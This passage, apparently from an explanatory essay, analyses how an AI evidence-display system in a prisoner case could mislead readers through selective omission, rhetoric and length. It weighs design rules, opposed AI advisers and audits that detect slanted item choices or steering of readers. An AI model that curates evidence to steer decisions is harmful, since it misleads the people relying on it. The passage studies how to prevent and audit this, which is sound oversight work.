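Designers might require the system to show equal numbers of items of evidence on each side. The table applies that rule to the phone example and to a second file, in which eight items point to Marsh and two to his cellmate. Each figure is the probability that the phone was Marsh's, as judged by someone who believes the display is complete.

| Items shown | File split five to five | File split eight to two |
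|---|---|---|
| All ten | 50% | 98% |
| Five pointing to Marsh, one to his cellmate | 94% | 94% |
| Two pointing to each man | 50% | 50% |

Listing equal numbers of items for each side prevents the mistake in the first file but causes one in the second, where the evidence is lopsided. Keeping the file's proportions works better. Four items pointing to Marsh and one to his cellmate would give 89% for the second file, which is still too low because a shorter list contains less evidence. To match the whole file exactly, the system would have to work out which conclusion the whole file supports, and the rule was meant to stop it from doing that.

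Opposed advisers can correct omissions without such a calculation, since each has a reason to present whatever the other left out. An adviser on Marsh's side would immediately present the four missing items. But the two advisers must be well matched. A prisoner with a weak chatbot would be at a disadvantage against a state agency with a strong one, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue. Running the same model on both sides avoids that problem, but if the model misreads a document, both advisers may miss the error.

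A fixed template would remove some of the rhetoric by giving every item the same plain sentence structure, with no compliments or expressions of confidence. This would probably help a little, because Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. But the facts would remain, and they were the most persuasive ingredient in the 2025 study.

A limit on length does more to reduce persuasion. Restricting the AI to human pace and length reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, although it remained as persuasive as the coached debaters. A short display is also easier to check. But a system that may show only six items has to leave more out, so the choice of items matters more.

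Auditors can check directly for slanted choices. They would take a sample of complete files, decide which way each item points and compare the files with what the system displayed. If the system chose six items at random from Marsh's file, it would show all five items against him about once in 42 attempts. One such display proves little, but ten from 20 evenly balanced files would be hard to attribute to chance. The auditors would then have to check whether the omitted items were less relevant, which is partly a matter of judgment.

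An audit could also measure how the display affects readers. The reviewer would give one group the complete file and another the display, then ask both what they would decide and what they thought the system would recommend. If people who saw the display were much more likely to favour refusal than people who read the file, the display would be steering them, even if the word "refuse" never appeared on the screen.
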